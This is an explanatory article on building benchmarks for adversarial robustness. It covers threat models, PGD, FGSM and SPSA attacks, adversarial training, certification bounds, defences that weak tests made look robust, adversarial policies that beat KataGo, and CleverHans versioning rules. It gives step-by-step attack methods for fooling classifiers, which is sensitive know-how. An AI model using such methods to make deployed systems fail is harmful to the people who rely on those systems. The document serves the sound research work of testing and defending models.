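# Designing a benchmark for adversarial robustness: worst-case testing, reference implementations and comparison with human perception

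## What an adversarial robustness benchmark consists of

An adversarial robustness benchmark is shared software, normally open-source, that measures how well a machine-learning model performs when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. An ordinary benchmark runs every model on the same test inputs and counts the right answers. A robustness benchmark also needs a search procedure, because the inputs that cause failures differ from model to model and are not known in advance. The search alters each test input within set limits and looks for a version that the model gets wrong. Most of the difficulties in designing such a benchmark come from this search. When it finds no errors, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor, and the score is high either way.

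*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons for running these tests. Some developers face a real attacker, such as a malware author trying to get past a virus scanner. Others imagine an attacker to find the worst that could happen to a system in an unpredictable environment. The third reason is scientific. Small changes to the input can reduce a classifier from better-than-human accuracy to random guessing, far below what any person would score, and the size of that gap is some measure of how differently machines and people decide. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where the tools are oldest.

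### How a small change can flip an answer

An image classifier is a function that takes the brightness values of a picture's pixels and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". It computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the model's parameters, which are often millions of adjustable values. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on one picture. It is small when the correct label scores well above the others and large when it does not. The gradient gives, for each quantity that feeds into the loss, the rate at which the loss would rise if that quantity increased slightly. To train a model, a developer computes the gradient with respect to the parameters and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and change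 the pixels to raise the loss.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a correctly classified picture a label of their choosing. They called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". Several that they made for AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, look almost identical to the originals, but AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich". Random noise was much less effective. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. The adversarial changes also transferred to some extent between networks. Digits altered to defeat one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in another of a different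 size, which made no errors when somewhat stronger random noise was added instead.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why tiny changes to an image can have a large effect. Suppose a label's score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, and an attacker may change each value by at most ε. The attacker adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. If the weights have average magnitude *m*, the score shifts by ε·*m*·*n*, which grows with the number of pixels even though no value changes by more than ε. For a small colour picture with 3,072 values and an ε of 8/255 of the brightness range, the shift is about 96 times *m*. If the signs of the changes were random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and with weights of equal magnitude the typical shift would be only about 1.7 times *m*. Deep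 networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they are close enough for the explanation to apply, because designers favour nearly linear components, which are easier to train.

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer has not changed. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat until it shows a dog, the model is right to answer "dog". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses a looser definition in its taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025), where an adversarial example is similar to the original input, for example under some distance measure, and changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker. A computer can check the distance, but people have to judge whether the correct answer is still the same.

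### The rules for the attacker

A threat model defines the attacker's goal, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. Carlini and colleagues regard it as part of the defence itself, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular label. A malware detector may only need to resist attempts to make malware look harmless, since few people would bother to make a harmless program look malicious.

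The perturbation budget is the largest change the rules allow. To state it, a benchmark designer needs a way of measuring the size of a change, and the usual measures are norms. Write δ for the list of changes to all the pixel values. Then

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. An ordinary digital picture stores the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and every other value by up to 8 at the same time. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance and limits the changes taken together. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, on a scale where full brightness is 1, the attacker can change one value by half the brightness range, or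 all 3,072 values of a small picture by about 2.3/255 each. Neither budget contains the other. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, far outside the ℓ2 budget, while changing one value by half the range is far outside the ℓ∞ budget.

Real attackers need not keep their changes within a norm bound, and Carlini and colleagues call threat models that impose one highly limited. They defend these models because they are precise and because a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Passing such a test does not show that the classifier would withstand that freer attacker. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) objects to testing at a single fixed budget. A classifier's accuracy falls as the budget grows, and the curves for two classifiers can cross, so the better one at 8/255 may not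 be the better one at 12/255. On one standard image set, moving away from the customary ℓ2 budget shifted 17 defences by at least five places in the ranking. The paper therefore recommends plotting the whole curve. It also extends the tests to the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes, and to ℓ0, which counts how many values have changed.

The last part of the rules is what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. NIST calls everything in between gray-box. White-box access tests a system against the worst case, even though that much access may be unrealistic. It also follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in security that a defender should not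 count on keeping the design secret. A model that withstands every possible white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse is not guaranteed.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes one of two image collections that come up constantly in this field. It contains 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values per picture. Each picture belongs to one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. Developers train on 50,000 pictures and test on the other 10,000, which include exactly 1,000 from each class. Because the pictures are so small, attacks on them take little compute.

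ImageNet is closer to ordinary photography. The version relevant here comes from an annual competition. From 2012 on, it had 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures and 100,000 test pictures, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Some classes are narrow, including 120 dog breeds. Paid workers on an online platform voted on whether each candidate picture showed the intended object. The organisers checked 1,500 test pictures by hand and found five wrong labels, so label errors of this sort can account for only a very small share of a model's mistakes.

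The usual budgets are 8/255 (ℓ∞) or 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the benchmark most often used for image classifiers, takes these values from earlier work, where they were chosen so that the correct label should stay the same under any perturbation within the budget.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The basic tool for searching inside a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it. The name is slightly confusing, since the attack climbs the loss. (It descends on the negative of the loss.) For an ℓ∞ budget ε it runs as follows:

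1. Start at a random point within the budget, by adding to every pixel value of the original picture *x* a random amount between −ε and +ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project back into the budget: if any value now lies more than ε from its value in the original picture, set it to the nearest value that does not. Keep it between black and full brightness too.
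5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then check whether the model's label is wrong.

In symbols, with θ for the parameters, *y* for the correct label, *L* for the loss and Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient is computed at the current picture *x*ᵗ, but the projection is always around the original *x*. Suppose a red value is 120 in the original, the budget is 8, the step is 2, and the random start puts the value at 117. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises by 2 each round until it reaches 129, and the projection brings it back to 128, where it remains. If a programmer mistakenly projected around the previous picture, the value would never hit the limit, and the total change would grow with every round. Keeping only the gradient's sign suits the ℓ∞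 budget, because moving one pixel to its limit doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

The basic iterative method of *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) is a direct forerunner of PGD. It uses the same small signed steps and the same clipping around the original picture, but it starts at the original picture instead of a random point near it. PGD's random start lets an attacker repeat the search from different places. Mądry and colleagues ran it 100,000 times on each of several pictures and found that the runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that the search could have missed isolated points with much higher loss.

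The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced in 2014, is the one-step form. It has no random start, and the single step is as long as the whole budget:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

For a linear model with two classes, this is exactly the most damaging change. For a deep network it is an approximation, since the slope at the original picture may not hold at the far end of the step. The approximation is often good enough. Goodfellow and colleagues used a step of about one brightness level out of 255 to change the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, gave to a picture. But they devised FGSM to demonstrate how linear neural networks are, and Carlini and colleagues warn against using it as the only test of a defence.

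Results for one CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, at a budget of 8/255, illustrate how much depends on the attack.

| Attack | Model from which the attacker took the gradients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
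| PGD, 7 steps | A copy with ordinary training only | 86.0% |

The network is the same in every row. Someone who had run only the last attack could have reported that it was almost immune.

### Adversarial training

That network owed its resistance to adversarial training, the most studied defence, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a problem with two nested parts:

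$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the allowed change δ that makes the loss on a picture as large as possible. The outer part is training, which searches for the parameters that make this worst loss small on average over the data. For each batch of training pictures, the developer runs PGD on every picture (seven steps of size 2 for the CIFAR-10 network) and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, guarantees that this adjustment goes in the right direction when the loss is smooth and the inner search finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, so the evidence for the method is experimental. In the experiments, the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily.

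The inner attack has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on a mixture of clean and FGSM pictures and cut its error on FGSM pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets a network can overfit to the narrow set of pictures FGSM produces and have no resistance to PGD. The model also has to be large enough, since their smallest networks returned the same class for every picture. Adversarial training also lowered ordinary accuracy. The wider of their two CIFAR-10 architectures reached 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

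Both figures have improved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained models, and the most robust of them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. That robust accuracy was measured with a stronger set of attacks than the 20-step PGD used to get 45.8% in 2017, so the comparison probably understates the progress.

### The parts and the questions they answer

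A benchmark puts these pieces together. Each part answers a question that a reader of the final score would otherwise have to guess at.

| Part | Question it answers | Example from image classification |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What should the model get right? | Labelling the CIFAR-10 test pictures |
| Threat model | What may the attacker do and know? | White-box, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 |
| Attack code | How hard did anyone search for failures? | PGD with a stated step size and number of steps |
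| Score | How do the results become one number? | Robust accuracy, with clean accuracy beside it |
| Models | What is there to compare? | A model zoo: trained models that anyone can load and test in the same way |
| Comparison level | What would count as a good result? | An earlier defence, an ordinary model, or people |
| Rules for updating | Will this year's score still mean something next year? | A condition for replacing the attacks when better ones appear |

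The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. For *N* test pictures,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. "For all" is the troublesome phrase. Croce and colleagues note that computing the figure exactly is intractable in general, so benchmarks run attacks and report the share of pictures on which every attack failed. That share is an upper bound. A better attack can lower it, and no attack can raise it.

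The comparison level gets less attention than the other parts. Papers on defences usually compare a new model with earlier defences, and Bunzel complains that they almost never report what a model without adversarial training would score on the same task. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model in clean accuracy, and the average gap across all the defended ImageNet models is 17.9 points. Part of the ImageNet gap comes from older or weaker architectures. The gap shrank to 8.5 points when he compared each model with an ordinary one of the same or the closest standard architecture.

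Whether a benchmark's results deserve trust depends largely on how well these parts meet three requirements. First, the benchmark has to test the worst case by searching for the most damaging change to each input rather than a typical one. Second, it needs reference implementations, which are public, versioned programs that a field agrees to use as the standard form of an attack or defence. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) point out in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that without them a high score may only reflect weak attack code. Third, it needs a comparison with human perception. People have to confirm that the altered pictures still match their labels, and someone has to measure how well people do on the same task.

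## Worst-case accuracy and why an average will not do

Writing robust accuracy with a minimum makes it easy to compare with accuracy under random noise. Let *c*(*x*+δ) be 1 when the model labels the changed picture correctly and 0 when it does not. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} c(x_i+\delta),\qquad \text{accuracy under noise}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[c(x_i+\delta)\big].$$

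Both formulas average over pictures, but they treat the possible changes to each picture differently. In robust accuracy, a single harmful δ reduces a picture's contribution to zero, whereas in accuracy under noise, a harmful δ counts only in proportion to how often the noise would produce it.

Tests on common image corruptions also report averages. The tester applies fog, blur, heavy compression and similar damage at several severities, without tailoring it to the model. Croce and colleagues, who rank models on corruptions separately, take the mean accuracy over all types and severities. This mean can hide a serious weakness. A model that scores 90% on fourteen kinds of corruption and 20% on a fifteenth averages 85.3%.

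### How far apart the two scores can be

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model gives a sense of the difference. With 3,072 pixel values, weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the worst-case shift in the score and the standard deviation under random signs are

$$3072\times 0.01\times \tfrac{8}{255}\approx 0.96\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{3072}\times 0.01\times \tfrac{8}{255}\approx 0.017.$$

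The ratio is √3,072, or about 55. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet models, it is about 388.

If the correct label leads by 0.5, an attacker needs little more than half the budget to overturn it. The effect of random signs at the full budget would have to be almost 29 standard deviations from the mean to do the same. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, puts the chance of that below 1 in 10¹⁷⁹, so random testing would almost certainly miss the failure.

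Real networks show the same split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 in several ways for *PRBench*, a benchmark for accuracy under random perturbations. They tested the resulting networks with random noise of up to 0.03 of the brightness range, slightly less than 8/255, and with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Still right under random noise | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
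|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| On pictures with random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The noise column covers only pictures that the network labelled correctly before any change. For the ordinary network, 89.82% of those pictures kept their correct label under at least 99% of the random changes. AutoAttack still found a change that made the network mislabel every one of them.

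### Combining several attacks

One attack can miss adversarial examples that a second attack finds. Zhang and colleagues trained another ResNet-18 to do well on the worst few of many random changes. It kept 33.45% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 0.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises a different loss. A careful tester therefore runs several attacks and then has to combine the results into one number.

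Suppose three attacks run on the same ten pictures.

| Attack | Pictures it fools | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| C | 7 | 90% |
| Average of the three accuracies | – | 70% |
| Worst case for each picture | 1 to 7 | 30% |

An attacker with all three programs can use whichever one works on a given picture, so the right figure is the worst-case accuracy, 30%. The 70% average is the accuracy against an attacker who picks a program at random and never checks whether it succeeded. Even the lowest accuracy against a single program, 60%, is twice the worst-case figure. Averaging also makes a model look more robust when the testing is worse. Adding a useless program D, which fools nothing, raises the average to 77.5% but leaves the worst case at 30%. DEEPSEC, an early benchmark, reported averages of this kind.

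In symbols, for attacks numbered *k* that produce changes δ⁽ᵏ⁾, the tester takes the minimum over attacks first and the average over pictures second:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{k} c\big(x_i+\delta_i^{(k)}\big).$$

The minimum should also include the unaltered picture, because a model that gets it wrong has already failed. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes it alongside FGSM, PGD with two different numbers of steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attack. AutoAttack reduces computation by running each attack only on the pictures that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks. In the example, A would run on ten pictures, B on six and C on four, which gives the same result with 20 runs instead of 30.

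### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certification works from the other side. A certifier, or verifier, is a program that tries to prove that no change within the budget can alter the label. If it succeeds, the picture is certainly safe, and if it fails, the question stays open. So

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

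The order also helps find software bugs. If an attack succeeds on a picture that a verifier has certified, either the attack program or the verifier has a bug.

Under a norm budget, computing the exact worst-case accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so every known exact method can take exponentially long. The difficulty comes from the switching units in a typical network, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. When the on/off state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but 100 units that could be on or off within the budget have about 10³⁰ combinations. Complete verifiers search these combinations with shortcuts that rule out many at once. Incomplete verifiers use an approximation that can underestimate robustness but never overestimate it.

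The simplest approximation is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound for every quantity in the network, layer by layer. Suppose two inputs, *a* and *b*, both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The first layer computes *a*+*b*, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and *a*−*b*, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose also that the correct label's lead is the sum of these two quantities minus 0.7. Adding the intervals gives a lead between −0.1 and 0.7, so the method cannot certify the input. But the sum is 2*a*, so the true lead lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and is always positive. The method ignores that both quantities depend on the same *b*, and such errors build up with every layer.

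The gap between the bounds depends mostly on how the developer trained the model. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured both bounds for two networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained the first adversarially. The second learned to imitate the first, with an added penalty that kept its intervals narrow.

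| Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack (upper bound) | Certified (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Trained for certification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The second network's robust accuracy is known to within 0.85 points, but the first network's could be anything from about 0% to 41.99%. The lower bound is about 0% because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten pictures within a limit of 1,000 seconds. The first network may well be more robust, but only the second has a guarantee, which came with a loss of almost 20 points of clean accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing* (2025) lists similarly close figures for older certified models, such as 35.4% accuracy under attack and 35.3% certified accuracy.

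The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list at this budget is 40.39%, for a network called SortNet. No label's score in SortNet can change by more than the largest change to any input value, so a prediction is proven robust if the top label leads by more than 16/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also ranks this family of methods first in this setting. The most robust model in Bunzel's survey has 75.28% accuracy under attack. Although the two figures come from different models, the 35-point gap between them is a fair measure of how much of the field's reported robustness is still unproven.

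Certified accuracy is higher at smaller budgets. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports a best certified accuracy of 78.1% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.141, less than a third of the customary 0.5. A certificate also holds only for the budget it was computed for. One network in the 2025 comparison has 70.6% certified accuracy at that ℓ2 budget but only 21.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. Croce and colleagues publish only upper bounds, because certificates often far underestimate the robustness of models not trained for certification.

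### What a weak attack hides

An upper bound is useful only if it is close to the true value. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the shortfall a name. They write *L*(θ) for the adversarial risk, the average loss when every input gets its worst allowed change, and *L̂*(θ, *f*) for the average loss when a particular attack *f* chooses the changes. The difference is the model's obscurity to that attack:

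$$\text{obscurity}(\theta,f)=L(\theta)-\hat{L}(\theta,f).$$

If each wrong answer has a loss of 1, a model that scores 75% under attack but has a true robust accuracy of 0% has an obscurity of 0.75. A weak attack always makes the model look better than it is, and testing on more pictures does not correct this. By contrast, an ordinary test score may be too high or too low by chance, and a larger test set brings it closer to the truth.

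Uesato and colleagues then attacked five published defences again. Several of the original tests had been transfer attacks, in which adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier are tried on the defended one. Where they could, Uesato and colleagues instead ran PGD on the defence and classifier as a single network. Where the gradient was missing or useless, they used SPSA, which needs only the model's outputs. SPSA shifts all the pixels slightly in a random pattern, then in the opposite pattern, and compares the two losses to estimate the slope along that pattern. It averages many such estimates before taking a step.

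| Defence | Data and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under the earlier kind of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (a generative model cleans the picture first) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | about 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | just under 47% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% |
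| Denoising network | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |

The denoising network gave no protection against an attacker who knew which defence was in use, even though it had won a public competition against more than 100 attacks designed without that knowledge.

The two CIFAR-10 rows matter most for a benchmark. PixelDefend beat adversarial training by 28 points under the weaker tests but lost by about 37 under the stronger ones, so a ranking based on the weaker tests would have put the wrong method first. Adversarial training held up because PGD was already a good search, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the pictures. The pattern extended beyond these five defences. A year later, Carlini and colleagues wrote that other researchers quickly showed most papers proposing defences to be incorrect.

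### The argument for testing the worst case

The case for worst-case scores rests on three premises.

1. The attacker chooses the input. The share of random inputs on which a model fails predicts how often it will fail only if the inputs arrive at random. Someone who wants a failure will send the failing input every time.
2. Attackers can find failures at a bearable cost and reuse them. Without this, the freedom to choose would be worth little, because the attacker would not know what to send.
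3. Good average performance does not reveal the failures. If it did, ordinary accuracy would be a sufficient test.

If all three premises hold, a tester has to search for failures as an attacker would. The first is true by definition wherever there is an attacker. The second and third are empirical, and image classifiers are not an ideal test of them, because the classifiers' average performance is not far above human level and people can dispute whether a slightly altered picture still has the same correct label.

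The board game Go avoids both problems. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The best programs are far stronger than any person, and the rules determine who has won. There is also no need for a perturbation budget, because an attacker can only make legal moves.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad players

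In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its parameters. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

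The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which is about how many continuations KataGo examined before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at this setting. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo's network wrongly evaluates as safe, and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

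This supports the third premise about as strongly as one case can. The second premise also holds up. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games, learned its trick and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The adversary transferred less well to other programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against. Those rates are low, but remarkable for a player that amateurs can beat.

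*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of training the weakness away. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, adding ring positions to a small share of the program's training games. In the second, attacker and defender took turns to train over nine rounds. The third was a new program built on a different type of network, the vision transformer. All three programs did well against the original adversary, and the researchers then trained new adversaries.

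| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, network of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The other adversaries used new versions of the ring, which a person can handle as easily as the old one. The defences did help, since attacks generally needed more computing than before, and the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But attacks often needed only a small fraction of the computing the defender had used, and the adversary that won 81% needed less than 5%. All of these programs would have scored excellently on a benchmark that tested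 them only against the 2022 adversary.

By ordinary standards, the programs are still well ahead of people. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's leading player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. He had five hours per game and KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won 2–1, as 台灣大紀元's *圍棋第一人 申真諝2：1擊退AI* (2026) reported. A month later the former champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing chaotic, seemingly idiotic moves, even after giving them nine stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remarks agree with the earlier experiments but are much weaker evidence than logged games. KataGo's training site lists stronger networks from March and April 2026, and the win rates from 2024 may not hold for them.

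Go is a single case, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But the example does show that being very good at a task is not enough to make a system robust.

### When nobody is attacking

Many systems have no attacker. A program that sorts a farm's photographs of its own crops has to handle dust, glare and cheap lenses, but a harmful change that random noise would produce once in 10¹⁷⁹ tries will never occur. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that many applications need only keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level, so the probability of a correct answer under random changes is a more practical measure than worst-case accuracy.

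Their results also supply part of the reply, because adversarial training improved accuracy under noise even more than training on noise did, while training on noise did not improve accuracy under AutoAttack. Their conclusion that robustness to noise generally comes "for free" with adversarial training is too generous, because their noise scores leave out pictures the model already got wrong without noise, and adversarial training produces more of those. Multiplying each noise score by the clean accuracy gives a rough estimate of accuracy under noise across all test pictures.

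| Training | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.08 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| On pictures with random noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

When there is no attacker and the noise is mild, the network trained on noise is the better choice, and a buyer who relied on a worst-case ranking would pick the wrong one. The adversarially trained network becomes the better choice only when the noise is heavy.

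Two other replies are stronger. The first is that random testing is an inefficient way to rule out rare failures, which matters in the settings Uesato and colleagues have in mind, where even one catastrophic failure is unacceptable. If 10,000 random trials produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), or 300 failures a day for a system that handles a million inputs daily. A directed search may find such a failure in minutes, although it cannot measure how often the failure would occur by itself.

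A system with no attackers now may also attract them later. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals trained with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weaknesses before their work. Soon after they published their attack, other people used it to beat several of the top programs.

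## Reference implementations of attacks

A worst-case score depends on a search that someone must program. CleverHans, a free, open-source library, is meant to spare researchers that work. Version 2.1.0 contains eleven attacks, including FGSM and SPSA, and code for adversarial training. Once a developer writes a thin adapter around a model, the library's attacks can run on it. Papernot and colleagues, who documented the library in a report first posted in 2016, also wanted researchers to use its attack implementations whenever they publish a robustness score.

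### The argument for shared code

Their argument starts from the fact that a reported score depends on the attack code as well as on the model. For a model θ and attack code *f*,

$$\text{reported accuracy}(\theta,f)=\text{robust accuracy}(\theta)+s(\theta,f),$$

where *s* is Uesato and colleagues' obscurity, here the share of pictures on which the code missed a harmful change. A reader sees only the sum.

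The argument also needs a premise about programmers, namely that two people who code the same attack separately will produce programs of different strength. Papernot and colleagues assert this without measuring it, and the evidence came later. If it is true, and one team tests model θ₁ with code *f* while another tests θ₂ with code *g*, their scores differ by

$$\big[\text{robust accuracy}(\theta_1)-\text{robust accuracy}(\theta_2)\big]+\big[s(\theta_1,f)-s(\theta_2,g)\big].$$

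If a new defence scores ten points higher than an older one, the scores alone don't show how much of the gap comes from a better defence and how much from a weaker attack written by its developers. Papernot and colleagues conclude that scores from different code are not comparable, and that everyone should therefore run the same code.

Using the same code for both models takes the programmer's skill out of the comparison, but a program can still suit one model better than another. The second bracket becomes *s*(θ₁, *f*) − *s*(θ₂, *f*), which is zero only if the code misses equally many failures on each model. The earlier attacks that Uesato and colleagues re-examined had missed far more failures on PixelDefend than on adversarial training.

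### Version numbers and what to report

A shared program changes over time, so "we used CleverHans" does not identify the exact code. CleverHans numbers its releases MAJOR.MINOR.PATCH, a common convention called semantic versioning. Normally, MAJOR goes up when programs written for the old version may stop working, MINOR for a new feature, and PATCH for a bug fix.

Papernot and colleagues add a rule for benchmarks. If a bug fix changes any accuracy someone might report, the next release gets a new MAJOR number, even if every old program still runs. They reason that users rely on the library to turn the description of an experiment into a number, so a fix that changes the number breaks something they depend on. Researchers should therefore compare only results that share a MAJOR number, and the release notes should state whether a new MAJOR release invalidates older results.

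Suppose a paper reports 60% accuracy under version 2.1.0, and the maintainers then find that one attack took steps half the intended size. Under ordinary versioning, they could release the correction as 2.1.1, and readers would assume that scores from the two versions are comparable. The CleverHans rule requires them to release it as 3.0.0, so that readers know not to compare the scores directly.

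According to the report, authors should state the library version, the attacks and the value of every setting. Anyone comparing a model with published scores should use the version that produced them; otherwise, they should use the latest. Authors must also describe the model family and how they prepared the data, because the library supplies no test sets or preprocessing. The preparation matters because a perturbation limit of 0.3 allows almost no change if the model takes brightness values from 0 to 255 and the attack is designed for a scale from 0 to 1.

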